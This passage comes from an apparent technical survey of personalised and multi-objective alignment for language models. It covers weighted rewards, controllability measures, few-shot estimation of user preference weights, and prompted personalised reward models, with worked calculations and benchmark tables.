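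Luo and colleagues tested this method on 945 questions, each with four equally weighted preferences, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5 on each preference. Compared with only listing the preferences in the prompt, the method raised Llama-3.2-1B's average rating from 3.07 to 3.23 and its average rating on the worst-served preference from 2.00 to 2.25. Qwen3-8B gained less, rising from 4.19 to 4.30 on average and from 3.23 to 3.42 on the worst-served preference. Removing only the weight adjustment reduced the average for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model from 2.99 to 2.88.

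The adjustment can work against a user whose weights are unequal. Suppose the stated weights are (0.8, 0.2), the rewards so far are 2 and 1, and τ is 1, its value in the experiments. The formula changes the weights to about (0.6, 0.4). This helps keep the model from neglecting the second preference, but a user who gave that preference a weight of 0.2 may not have minded the neglect.

A separate experiment varied the weights on helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2. MATO produced a better front than the other training-free methods. Methods that trained on the two rewards produced smoother fronts, but their overall scores were generally lower. MATO took 0.16 seconds per token, about three times as long as a single trained model.

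### Which weights to train on

A model that serves every user must be trained on some selection of weights. Lee and colleagues studied that choice using a policy that takes the weights as text, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and is trained by reinforcement learning on the weighted reward. They drew the training weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of weights that add up to 1 and can favour either near-equal or extreme values.

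None of the three fixed distributions of weights tested worked for every pair of objectives. The one that favoured near-equal weights did best for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it made the Pareto front collapse for humour and helpfulness. Favouring extreme weights restored that front.

Their method, MAESTRO, changes the distribution during training. An adversary picks the Dirichlet parameters α that make the policy's weighted total as low as possible, while the policy learns to raise it:

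max over policies, min over α, of E[w · J(w)], with w drawn from Dirichlet(α).

J(w) contains the policy's average scores when the prompt states weights w. In each round, the policy answers eight prompts under sampled weights, and the adversary shifts α towards weights with low totals. The policy then trains on 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution. Using a distribution instead of only the worst weights stops the training target from changing abruptly.

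With Llama 2 7B on BeaverTails, MAESTRO's mean inner product for harmlessness and helpfulness was 1.32, against 1.12 for Bone Soups, the next best of the five methods compared. At the weights with the worst results, the inner products were 0.76 and 0.41. Training took 9 GPU hours, and MAESTRO's Pareto front matched or exceeded that of policies trained separately for each setting. On summarisation, where the two objectives barely conflict, MAESTRO came third on mean inner product.

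The trained policy could also follow weights on a pair of objectives it had not been trained on. After it was trained on one pair, its scores on the other spanned a range four to five times as wide as the original model's with the same prompts.

A total can be low even when the policy serves those weights as well as possible. With the three answers from the previous section, (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the best possible total is 10 when all the weight is on helpfulness but only 5 when the weights are equal. The adversary would keep choosing equal weights even if the policy could do no better there. Lee and colleagues replace raw scores with smoothed ranks when updating α, which removes differences in scale but doesn't solve this problem.

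In one example, the policy was asked which animals one can hunt for fun. It listed game animals when all the weight was on helpfulness, added a reminder about local laws and licences when the weights were equal, and refused to answer when all the weight was on harmlessness.

### Does behaviour follow the weights?

The fourth premise is that a policy follows the reward it is given. This is easier to test when the user states the weights, because a failure to follow them cannot come from misreading the user's examples. But de las Heras Molins and colleagues show that a policy can do well on the standard measures and still ignore the weights.

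Hypervolume doesn't depend on which weights produced which outcome. For example, a policy might score (8, 2) on helpfulness and brevity when all the weight is on helpfulness, and (2, 8) when it is all on brevity. A second policy that swaps these two outcomes has the same hypervolume, 28 when measured from (0, 0).

Expected utility appears to take the weights into account:

EU = E_w[max over outcomes v of w · v].

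For each set of weights, though, the formula uses the best outcome the policy produced under any weights. With weights spread evenly from 0 to 1, both policies have an expected utility of 6.5. But a user of the second policy who cares only about helpfulness gets a score of 2, while the formula counts it as 8.

De las Heras Molins and colleagues measure controllability with Spearman's rank correlation, calculated separately for each objective d. They run the policy under n sets of weights and rank the runs twice, once by the weight on objective d and once by the return the policy earned on it. The measure is

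ρ_d = cov(weight ranks, return ranks) / (σ of weight ranks · σ of return ranks).

A ρ of 1 means that a higher weight always brought a higher return, 0 means no consistent relationship, and −1 means that a higher weight always brought a lower return. If helpfulness weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 produce scores of 2, 3, 5, 4 and 8, only the 5 and the 4 are out of order, and ρ is 0.9.

The researchers tested agents in three games: Tetris, a version of Snake with many competing snakes, and a team battle game. Some agents received the weights as input, while others received no weights and trained on the unweighted sum of the rewards. For each algorithm and game, the researchers trained 30 agents and tested the best on 30 evenly spaced sets of weights.

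| Game | Agent | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Rank correlation by objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team battle | Ignores weights | 1.330 | 2.307 | undefined |
| Team battle | Receives weights | 0.365 | 1.690 | experience 0.737, survival 0.520, towers 0.056 |
| Snake | Ignores weights | 1.168 | 1.990 | undefined |
| Snake | Receives weights | 1.021 | 1.971 | avoiding collisions 0.959, food −0.160, remains −0.655 |
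| Tetris | Ignores weights | 0.127 | 5.680 | undefined |
| Tetris | Receives weights | 0.428 | 5.817 | combos 0.874, fast drops 0.733, rotation 0.695 |

In two of the three games, the agent that could not see the weights had the higher hypervolume and expected utility, partly because it was a stronger player. A fairer comparison for the agent that received the weights is a third agent, trained with the same multi-objective algorithm but without the weights as input. In the team battle game, hypervolume barely distinguished these two agents (0.365 with the weights and 0.345 without). The difference was clear in Snake and Tetris.

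The correlations also show that an agent can fail to follow the weights on individual objectives. In Snake, raising the weight on eating other snakes' remains tended to lower the return from eating them. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem in the reward design, which gave 0.01 for eating remains and subtracted 1 for a collision. In the team battle game, the weight on destroying towers had almost no effect. The Tetris agent responded well on all three objectives. When the researchers put all the weight on rotation halfway through a game, the agent began rotating pieces much more often after a short delay.

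Rank correlation ignores the size of a change, so a policy scores 1 even if its helpfulness rises only from 5.00 to 5.01, as long as it rises with every increase in the weight. The measure can also give a score below 1 to a policy that follows the weights perfectly. If the front is dented so that weighted sums can select only two outcomes, the ideal policy switches from one to the other as the weight increases. With ten evenly spaced weights and a switch in the middle, its correlation is 0.87.

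These experiments involved games, but the language-model results show a similar discrepancy. In Lin and colleagues' tests on Alpaca-7B, GenARM had a higher hypervolume than either multi-objective decoding or Rewarded Soups, but the lowest mean inner product of the three. Its outcomes covered a wider area, but their totals under users' weights were lower on average. In Xie and colleagues' rerun, GenARM again had a higher hypervolume than multi-objective decoding and a lower mean inner product.

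The mean inner product is a better check because it pairs each outcome with the weights that produced it, but a policy can still score well on it without using the weights. A policy that always scores (6, 6) has a mean inner product of 6. A policy whose scores move steadily from (2, 8) to (8, 2) as the weight on helpfulness rises from 0 to 1 has the same mean over all weights. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in another of their measures, the gap between the best-served and worst-served weights, which can be small because a policy doesn't use the weights. Their two-objective tests and those of Lin and Xie and colleagues already vary the weights in steps of 0.1, so calculating rank correlations would require no new responses.

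## Estimating a new user's weights from a few comparisons

Most people can say which of two responses they prefer, but not whether their weight on helpfulness is 0.4 or 0.7. A system that estimates the weights from such choices relies on a few examples being enough to determine them.

### One update by hand

A new user compares the two responses used earlier to introduce weighted sums. The user prefers response 2, which scores 3 points lower on helpfulness than response 1 but 4 points higher on brevity. The system has no earlier data on this user, so it starts from weights of (0, 0).

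Let d be the scores of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, here (−3, 4). A step of size 0.1 that reduces the Bradley–Terry loss gives

new w = w + 0.1 · (1 − σ(w · d)) · d.

The term in brackets is the probability of the rejected response under the current weights. With zero weights it is 0.5, so the new weights are 0.1 · 0.5 · (−3, 4) = (−0.15, 0.2).

The negative weight makes the user seem to dislike helpfulness. If two responses are equally brief and one is 5 points more helpful, these weights give the more helpful one only a 32% chance of being chosen. A user whose true weights are (0.4, 0.6) would also probably have rejected response 1, but would choose the more helpful response in this second pair 88% of the time. The original choice suggested only that 4 points of brevity outweighed 3 points of helpfulness. The update moves each weight in proportion to the difference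 between the two responses on that objective, whatever the reason for the choice.

Repeating the same trade-off doesn't help. If the user again gives up 3 points of helpfulness for 4 points of brevity, the weights move further in the same direction, to about (−0.22, 0.29). A different kind of pair is more useful. Suppose that, after the first update, the system instead offers a response that is 4 points more helpful and 3 points briefer than the alternative. Under the weights (−0.15, 0.2), the user has a 50% chance of picking it. If the user does, the weights become (0.05, 0.35), and both are now positive.

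The system could also assume from the start that the weights are positive and add up to 1. If the user never makes mistakes, the first choice shows that the weight on helpfulness is at most 4/7, which excludes 43% of the possible range. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the choice excludes no weights, since a user with weights (0.7, 0.3) would still make it 29% of the time. One comparison is therefore not enough even for two weights. The number needed depends on the number of weights, the assumptions about them and the pairs that the user sees.

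### Features learned from many raters

The example took the helpfulness and brevity scores as given. The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues learns its scores from data. A neural network turns a prompt x and a response y into d numbers, φ(x, y), called reward features. The reward for user h is

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y).

Gradient descent adjusts the shared network and every rater's weights together to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons labelled with the rater who made them. Raters don't have to explain their choices, and nobody has to name the qualities the features measure. The model needs enough features to express the raters' tastes, but too many can turn it into a separate reward model for each rater.

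With the network frozen for a new user, each comparison consists of d known differences and a yes-or-no answer, so fitting w_h is an ordinary logistic regression. Its loss is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The system can then pass the fitted weights to any method that accepts stated weights.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same architecture, which they called PReF, in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They found that the shared training stage is less stable than the fit for a new user, because the features and weights multiply each other and the result depends heavily on random starting values. PReF therefore penalises large weights and starts from a singular value decomposition of the table of users' choices, which extracts the main patterns in who agrees with whom.

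Their analysis shows why a learned weight can be hard to interpret. Like every weight, it depends on scale, but it also depends on how training mixed the features, because a different mixture with adjusted weights makes the same predictions. We therefore cannot tell from the comparisons whether a feature measures brevity or a blend of brevity and formality. When Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label the main patterns in their learned scores, its labels, such as "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", were close to the traits they had used to simulate users. Even so, a weight on a learned feature is mainly useful for predicting choices and does not measure how much someone cares about a named quality.

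### More raters or more comparisons from each

A developer who can pay for 2,000 comparisons might ask 20 people for 100 each or 200 people for 10 each. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound that bears on this choice. It limits the gap between a model's average loss on the training data and its average loss over the whole population of users. With m raters and n comparisons from each, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

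gap ≤ (1 / 3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm · (V_within / n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ).

The loss ranges from 0 to 1. V_within is how much the loss varies from one comparison to the next for the same user, averaged over users. V_between is how much the average loss varies from user to user. Increasing n, the number of comparisons per user, shrinks only the V_within term, because more answers from one user provide no information about users who weren't sampled.

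For illustration, take V_within = 0.04, V_between = 0.01 and δ = 0.05:

| Raters | Comparisons from each | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0.149 |
| 20 | unlimited | 0.148 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.030 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.014 |

Unlimited comparisons from the same 20 people barely improve the guarantee. Spreading the original 2,000 comparisons over 200 people makes it five times tighter.

The bound is a limited guide to collecting data. A small gap does not mean a small error, since a model can do equally badly on the raters and on everyone else. This version also assumes a model fixed in advance. For a model selected by training, the paper proves a similar bound with an extra term that grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable models. One comparison can't determine a rater's weights, as the hand-worked update shows, yet both versions, taken literally, imply that one comparison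 per rater is best. A reward-feature model needs many raters and several comparisons from each. In the paper's simulations, accuracy for new users rose as the number of raters increased from 20 to 100, with roughly the same number of comparisons from each.

### How many comparisons a simulated user needs

The simulated users were the rules described earlier, and the 13 text traits they liked or disliked included the length of the response, its share of adverbs, alliteration, and how many of its words were synonyms of words in the prompt. The model, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, never saw these traits. It learned 32 features from the choices of 60 simulated raters, then fitted weights for 500 held-out users. Barreto and colleagues measured how often it predicted those users' choices on new pairs:

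| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 30 | 77% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 90 | 79% |

A shared reward model with no personalisation scored 63%. The personal model scored lower than this with five or fewer comparisons, but 8 points higher with ten. Most of the remaining gain came by 30 comparisons, although the score at 30 has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

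These numbers are plausible given how the simulated users were built. Each user either likes or dislikes each of 13 traits, which makes 8,192 possible users. One answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so identifying any user with certainty would take at least 13 answers. A model can predict many choices before that, because two users who differ on one trait still agree on most pairs. The simulated users also never contradicted themselves, whereas real people do, so a system needs more comparisons from them to average out the inconsistencies.

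Other ways of using ten comparisons did worse. Fitting each user's weights on the internal features of the shared reward model scored 63%, no better than using that model unchanged. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without rater identities miss the differences between users. However, this method also fit 1,024 weights per user instead of 32, which could also explain the poor result. A version that kept the Gemma network frozen and trained a small non-linear network on top of it scored 55% or less.

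The researchers also gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten of a user's comparisons in the prompt, and both models predicted the user's other choices about as well as chance. Both date from 2024 and are well behind current models, so the result is weak evidence about what prompting can do now. The prompt was also poorly suited to the task. The researchers told the models to act as an impartial judge and be as objective as possible, and they presented the comparisons as help in understanding the task, without explaining that the comparisons reflected one person's taste.

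Barreto and colleagues suspect that the models ignored the examples and applied a general standard of quality, which had little to do with adverbs or alliteration. A further test supports this. For a simulated user who cared only about helpfulness, as scored by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 63% of the time without examples and 62% with ten.

The fitted rewards carried over to best-of-n sampling, with up to 40 responses per prompt from two larger Gemma models. Selecting with rewards fitted to 30 comparisons gave the simulated users better responses than selecting with the shared reward, and the advantage grew with the number of responses available.

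A less artificial test used 8 or 10 public reward models, each trained on human comparisons, instead of the rules. The reward-feature model learned from all but one, then fitted weights for the remaining one from 50 comparisons. It matched or beat the shared model in most cases. The test used only pairs on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority, so the advantage would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

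### Constraints, starting points and user embeddings

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same structure as the reward-feature model but requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. This prevents the mistake in the hand-worked update. Starting from equal weights, the same choice and step size give about (0.37, 0.63) once the result is moved to the nearest allowed weights, which is close to the user with weights (0.4, 0.6). But LoRe can't describe someone who dislikes a quality unless it has learned a separate feature for the opposite quality.

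Another remedy is to learn starting weights instead of starting from zero. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with Meta Reward Modeling, which treats each training user as practice for adapting to a new one. The method splits each training user's comparisons into a small part and a large part. An inner loop takes one step from the shared starting weights using the small part. An outer loop then measures the loss of the adapted weights on the large part, and changes both the starting weights and the features to reduce it, so the starting weights are trained to work well after one step. If they were (0.6, 0.4), the hand-worked choice would move them to about (0.44, 0.62), and neither weight would be negative.

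The outer loop also gives more influence to users whose preferences the model still predicts badly. It multiplies each user's loss L by σ((L − τ)/γ), where τ is a threshold set by the other users' losses and γ controls how sharply this factor changes around τ. Without this factor, training could lower the average loss by neglecting users with unusual tastes.

In variational preference learning (VPL, 2024), an encoder network turns the user's comparisons into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the user and replaces fitted weights. The reward model takes this embedding and the response as input. A new user requires only one pass through the encoder, and the reward can depend on the embedding in ways that a weighted sum can't express. But training doesn't force the reward model to use the embedding. The encoder may end up giving every user nearly the same embedding, a failure called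 posterior collapse, and the reward then no longer adapts to the user.

*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) diagnoses this collapse by inventing a user who makes the opposite choice in every comparison. VPL's encoder outputs a probability distribution over embeddings. A collapsed encoder gives the original user and the opposite user almost the same distribution, while a working one gives them distributions with opposite centres and the same spread. The paper's method uses this mirrored pattern to guide training. Logistic regression on fixed features has this property automatically, because reversing every choice reverses the sign of every fitted weight. LoRe lacks it because its weights cannot be negative.

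PAL (2024) gives each user an ideal point in a learned space and, in one version, rewards responses for being close to it. This can represent a user who likes answers of medium length, whereas a weight on length can only reward longer answers or shorter ones. PAL builds each ideal point as a mixture of a few shared prototypes, which makes it easier to estimate. Barreto and colleagues point out that this mixture can't represent a user whose ideal point lies outside the region the prototypes span.

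A fixed embedding or list of weights doesn't reveal how reliable the estimate is. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, combine an encoder with weights on shared features in a method called VRF. Each comparison yields an estimate of the user and a measure of its uncertainty, and the more certain estimates count for more. VRF then predicts

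P(A preferred to B) = σ(μ / √(1 + πs²/8)),

where μ is the weighted difference between the two responses and s² measures how much the features disagree about them. If μ is 2 and the features agree completely, the prediction is 88%. If s² is 8, it falls to 73%. This makes VRF more cautious when a user's weight is spread over features that point in different directions.

### The same methods with real annotators

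PRISM is a collection of ratings that people from 75 countries gave to language models' responses. A new user in these tests supplies about four comparisons on average. Three papers report accuracy for such users:

| Method | Bose and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model | Cai and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model | Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 0.6-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 61.0% | 64.2% | 60.2% |
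| VPL | 58.2% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 59.0% | 61.4% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.1% | 59.7% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | – | 64.9% | – |
| VRF | – | – | 61.6% |

LoRe's 10-point gain appears only in its own paper. In both reruns, LoRe did slightly worse than a model with no personalisation. Cai and colleagues' rerun is the closer match to the original experiment, since it also fits small layers on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model and splits the users in the same way. Each new method came first in the paper that introduced it, but the methods introduced in the two later papers beat the unpersonalised model by only 0.7 and 1.4 points.

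More comparisons per person help somewhat. On Reddit TLDR, where annotators choose between two summaries of a post, each new user supplied 50 comparisons. With 100 from each training user, Meta Reward Modeling reached 69.0%, LoRe 68.6% and the unpersonalised model 67.8%. Cai and colleagues highlight larger gains, but these come from a version of their method built on a newer reward model than most of the baselines use. The figures here and in the table therefore use the version built on the older model.

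Part of the small gain on PRISM seems to come from the learned starting point. When Cai and colleagues removed it and trained each user's weights separately, accuracy for new users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, below the unpersonalised model. Removing the extra influence for hard-to-predict users lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. Even with that extra influence, accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new users was 37.9%, worse than guessing. Some of those users probably have unusual tastes, but with so few test comparisons per person, others would land in the bottom tenth by chance.

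The results for the number of features are similar. Meta Reward Modeling gained slightly from using two features instead of one and nothing from adding more. For the simulated users with 13 traits, the reward-feature model needed at least 32 features to stay accurate when users disagreed strongly. Real annotators may differ less than those simulated users, or a few comparisons may be too few to reveal the differences, and these results can't distinguish the two explanations.

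VRF's clearer benefit was better calibration. On PRISM, the average mismatch between its predicted probabilities and users' actual choices was 0.027, compared with 0.084 for the unpersonalised model. A system could use these better-calibrated probabilities to decide when to fall back on a shared reward or ask another question.

### Choosing the questions

All these results take the user's comparisons as they come. A system that can choose which pairs to show should need fewer. PReF selects the pair about which its current weights are least certain, using the matrix

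H = Σ σ′(w · d) · d dᵀ + βI.

The sum is over past comparisons, σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid, I is the identity matrix and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights. H is large in directions that past comparisons have tested. The uncertainty about a new pair with difference d is proportional to √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d).

After the hand-worked update, with β = 1, another pair that trades 3 points of helpfulness for 4 points of brevity has an uncertainty of 2.2. A pair in which one response is 4 points more helpful and 3 points briefer has an uncertainty of 5.0. PReF would therefore ask about the second pair, which is the question that corrected the sign of the helpfulness weight. But if the system already assumed that everyone likes both qualities, this question would be almost useless, and the system should ask about a different trade-off.

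In tests with simulated users and a reward model of 0.5 billion parameters, Shenfeld and colleagues found that 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. PReF also gained more from additional answers than the embedding methods did. From 5 to 20 answers, its score rose from 77% to 85%, while VPL's rose from 78% to 80% and PAL's from 56% to 61%.

They then tested the method on 28 volunteers, using features learned entirely from simulated users. Each volunteer answered 15 questions and then judged 15 pairs of responses, comparing GPT-4o's default with a version personalised using the fitted weights. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). They didn't see responses personalised for anyone else, so some of the gain could come from changes that most people would like.

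UserAlign has a narrower goal, which is to find the best response to one prompt. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, start with a pool of 20 texts or 40 images and describe each with features from a general-purpose pretrained model, so they need no data from other raters. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It fits weights to the user's answers so far and finds the response that scores highest.
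2. It searches the weights that are still possible for the rival that could beat this response by the most.
3. If even that lead would be very small, it stops and returns the current favourite.
4. Otherwise, it asks the user to choose between the two and discards weights that conflict with the answer.

The last step needs fewer questions because it treats every answer as free of error. Under the usual Bradley–Terry assumptions, any answer could be a slip, so the set of possible weights shrinks much more slowly. But treating answers as certain is riskier for the user. In the hand-worked example, a user with weights (0.7, 0.3) would choose response 2 by chance 29% of the time, and UserAlign would then permanently discard that user's true weights. Pădurean and colleagues argue that people have clear and stable preferences during a short session about one task.

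They tested the method with 960 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half of them played the role of a described person and half followed their own tastes. For those following their own tastes, the table shows how often the selected response beat the model's default response:

| Task | Questions | Response picked at random | Selected after random questions | Selected by UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
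| Food recommendations | 5 | 44% | 73% | 79% |
| Food recommendations | 10 | 44% | 77% | 86% |
| Images | 10 | 42% | 78% | 80% |
| Images | 20 | 42% | 79% | 82% |

Most of the improvement came from asking any questions at all. Choosing them well added 6 to 9 points for food. For images it added 2 to 3 points, which is less than the standard error of 3 to 4 points on each figure. The gain was larger among participants playing a role, at 6 to 11 points, perhaps because a short written description is easier to follow consistently than one's own taste.

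UserAlign also starts again with every prompt. Ten comparisons may be worthwhile for an image that someone will use for months, but not for a dinner suggestion. PReF estimates weights from a user's 15 answers and can reuse them on later prompts, as long as the features it learned from other users also capture what this person wants.

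## Reward models that read a user's past choices in the prompt

Fitted weights can express only the tastes that the shared features cover. A reward model built on a language model can avoid this limit, because developers can put the user's past choices in its prompt and the model can infer what they have in common. If a user always picks the answer that admits uncertainty, the model can detect that preference without a learned feature for it. The model must still distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one in each pair.

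### Raw comparisons and written summaries

In the simplest design, the input contains a few earlier questions, each with the response the user chose and the one they rejected, both labelled. The new question and one candidate response follow, and the model scores that response. Developers train the model on many users' comparisons with the usual loss, except that every score depends on the examples. They then don't have to retrain it for a new user. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) treats reward modelling as learning to infer a person's reward function from a few labelled comparisons.

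Raw comparisons are long, and most of their text is about the question's topic rather than the user's taste. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show how this can mislead a model. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model on simulated users who preferred hearing about either cats or dogs. With three past comparisons in the input, it predicted every choice correctly. When new users chose between birds and rabbits instead, its accuracy fell to 72.5%.

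Their method, PLUS, adds a second language model that turns the user's history into a short summary z, of at most 50 or 100 words. The reward model sees the summary instead of the history. The two models train in alternation. The reward model learns to predict choices from the current summaries, and the summariser learns by reinforcement learning, with this reward for each summary:

log σ(r(x, chosen | z) − r(x, rejected | z)).

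The summariser's reward is the reward model's loss with the sign reversed, so a summary scores well only if it helps to predict the user's next choice. Before training, the summariser described one pet owner as preferring "short, factual information". After training, one of its summaries described a user interested in cat behaviour and not in dogs.

PLUS did well on two sets of simulated users, both based on a public collection of rated responses. In UF-P-2, each user always chooses the response with the higher rating for helpfulness, or always the one with the higher rating for honesty. In Nam and colleagues' version of UF-P-4, users care about some subset of four qualities. The reward models in this table had 0.5 billion parameters, and the summariser had 3 billion:

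| Information about the user | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 53.5% |
| Raw comparisons | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| Summary from an untrained summariser | 59.9% | 56.9% |
| PLUS summary | 69.4% | 62.1% |
| The user's true preference, stated in words | 69.1% | 70.6% |

Training the summariser mattered more than its size. Summaries by GPT-4o, given to a 3-billion-parameter reward model, produced only 59.3% on UF-P-2.

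The results for real people are much weaker. On PRISM, PLUS predicted 62.9% of choices in new conversations with people from its training data, compared with 59.8% for a model with no information about the user. For people who were not in its training data, the unpersonalised model did better, predicting 62.9% of choices compared with 59.7% for PLUS.

Nam and colleagues also gave the summaries to larger models. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting new PRISM users' choices rose from 65.9% to 72.1%, but GPT-4.1 scored 74.35% with or without them. Answers that GPT-4o wrote with the summaries beat its default answers 72% of the time. A reward model given people's survey ratings of what they valued judged these comparisons, and a model of this kind had predicted only 62.3% of new users' actual choices. The 72% is therefore weak evidence that the users themselves would have preferred the personalised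 answers.

A written summary has one practical advantage that fitted weights and embeddings lack. The user can read it and correct it.

### A persona checked against the user's choices

SynthesizeMe also describes the user in words, but it needs no training of the model that does the judging. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, designed it for people who have supplied only 5 to 15 comparisons. The system works in four steps:

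1. It shows a language model pairs of responses that the user has already compared, without the user's answers. The model guesses which response the user chose and explains why. The system discards every wrong guess along with its explanation.
2. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the user's comparisons and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some comparisons it has held back.
3. The model turns those explanations into a short persona.
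4. With the persona in the prompt, the system repeats the guessing to find the most informative past comparisons. The final prompt contains the persona and these comparisons.

SynthesizeMe uses the user's choices both as text and to filter which explanations it keeps. If the user had made the opposite choices, it would have kept the explanations it now discards. It can therefore respond to the choices even if the model has trouble telling a chosen response from a rejected one in its prompt.

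A handful of comparisons can't reliably filter out bad explanations, though. If the system holds back three comparisons, a set of explanations with no predictive value still has a one in eight chance of getting all three right. Among ten such independent sets, the chance that at least one does so is 74%.

Ryan and colleagues tested the method on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The table compares an ordinary prompted judge, the same judge with SynthesizeMe, and a shared reward model fine-tuned on the same kind of data with no information about the user:

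| Llama model | Arena: judge | Arena: SynthesizeMe | Arena: shared reward model | PRISM: judge | PRISM: SynthesizeMe | PRISM: shared reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 54.2% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 51.7% | 52.1% | 61.7% |
| 8 billion | 53.7% | 61.6% | 68.3% | 52.8% | 55.2% | 64.3% |
| 70 billion | 56.7% | 62.0% | 71.5% | 54.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

The personalised prompts helped the two larger models and hardly affected the smallest. The shared reward model was still more accurate than the prompted judges at every size. The comparison disadvantages the prompted judges, because the researchers kept only pairs on which five such judges had disagreed. The shared model had also been trained on thousands of comparisons from the same sources. But adding personas to the shared model raised or lowered its accuracy by little more than a point.

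The persona seems to contribute less than the selected comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, the 70-billion-parameter judge scored 62.0% with the comparisons alone. With the persona alone it scored 53.7%, lower than with no information about the user. The personas are also rather generic. PRISM participants had stated what they wanted from an assistant, and GPT-4o-mini judged that 56% of the largest model's personas strongly matched their own user's statement. When the researchers paired personas with random users, it still judged 46 to 47% of them to be a match.

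SynthesizeMe had mixed results with newer judges. In single runs, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on PRISM from 56.5% to 57.8% but lowered it on Chatbot Arena from 68.1% to 66.4%. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Gemini's developers may have trained it on the public Arena comparisons, which would help it judge them without SynthesizeMe.

### Joining each response to its score

In a written prompt, hundreds of words may separate the label "chosen" from the end of its response. *Group Preference Optimization* (GPO; Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) avoids this by combining each question, response and score into a single token before a transformer processes them. A separate, frozen language model converts each question-response pair into one embedding by averaging its internal states over all the tokens. GPO then attaches the score that a group of people gave the response. A candidate response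 enters the transformer in the same form, with a zero in place of the score.

The transformer receives no information about position, so the order of the examples makes no difference. Each candidate can draw on the scored examples but not on the other candidates. In training, the system picks a group, splits its data at random into m examples and some targets, and adjusts the transformer to maximise

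Σ log p(score of target i | the m scored examples, target i).

Because m varies during training, the same transformer can later work with a few examples or many. The frozen language model never changes.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on survey opinions, using embeddings from a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. GPO predicted how a new group's answers would divide among the options, given the group's results on 15 or 20 other questions. Its predictions were on average 7.1% closer to the real distribution than the next-best method's for US demographic groups, and 8.4% closer for countries. When the researchers put the same kind of examples in an ordinary prompt on the US survey, the language models did worse than with no examples. GPO also predicted individuals' answers best in a test with 100 people from each of 15 surveys.

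Survey answers suit this method because each option is a short phrase and everyone answers the same questions. Averaging over all the tokens of a full-page response may lose the details that made a user choose it.

### Writing samples instead of choices

*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to use one sample of the user's writing instead of comparisons. The model reads the sample and two candidate responses, reasons about tone and phrasing, and then scores how well each response matches the sample.

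The researchers built the training pairs from news articles, emails and essays by 63 authors. The better response in each pair was another text by the same author, or a text with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The worse one came from a different author or from a language model, which sometimes imitated the author's style. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied written reasoning and scores, and the researchers removed cases where its scores contradicted the known answer.

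The reward model first learned to reproduce this reasoning. It then trained with reinforcement learning, receiving a reward of 1 for scoring the right response higher, 0 for scoring it lower and −1 for output in the wrong format. On news articles by three new authors, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 77.6% before training to 86.1% after the first stage and 93.8% after both. On kinds of writing missing from the training data, such as blogs and chat logs, it reached 92.3%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored slightly higher on both tests with no special training.

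These figures measure how well a model recognises an author, but people don't always want to read what they would write. Someone who sends rambling emails may prefer an assistant that doesn't ramble. The design also doesn't test whether a model can use a user's past choices, because its prompt contains none. *P-Check* (Seo and Lee, 2026) takes a related approach in which the model writes a checklist before scoring.

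### Reversing the choices

Wang and colleagues used the label-swapping test mentioned under the third premise to check directly whether prompted reward models read the choices. They trained models on raw comparisons and then measured the flip rate, the share of initially correct predictions that change after the swap.

The users were simulated, and each supplied four comparisons. UF-P-2 again had one type of user who valued helpfulness and one who valued honesty. UF-P-4 added users who valued only truthfulness or only instruction following. In the third dataset, PersonalLLM, each user's choices came from that user's own weighting of ten reward models.

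The flip rate averaged 14.05% across the three datasets and two models. On UF-P-2, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model changed only 6.83% of its correct predictions.

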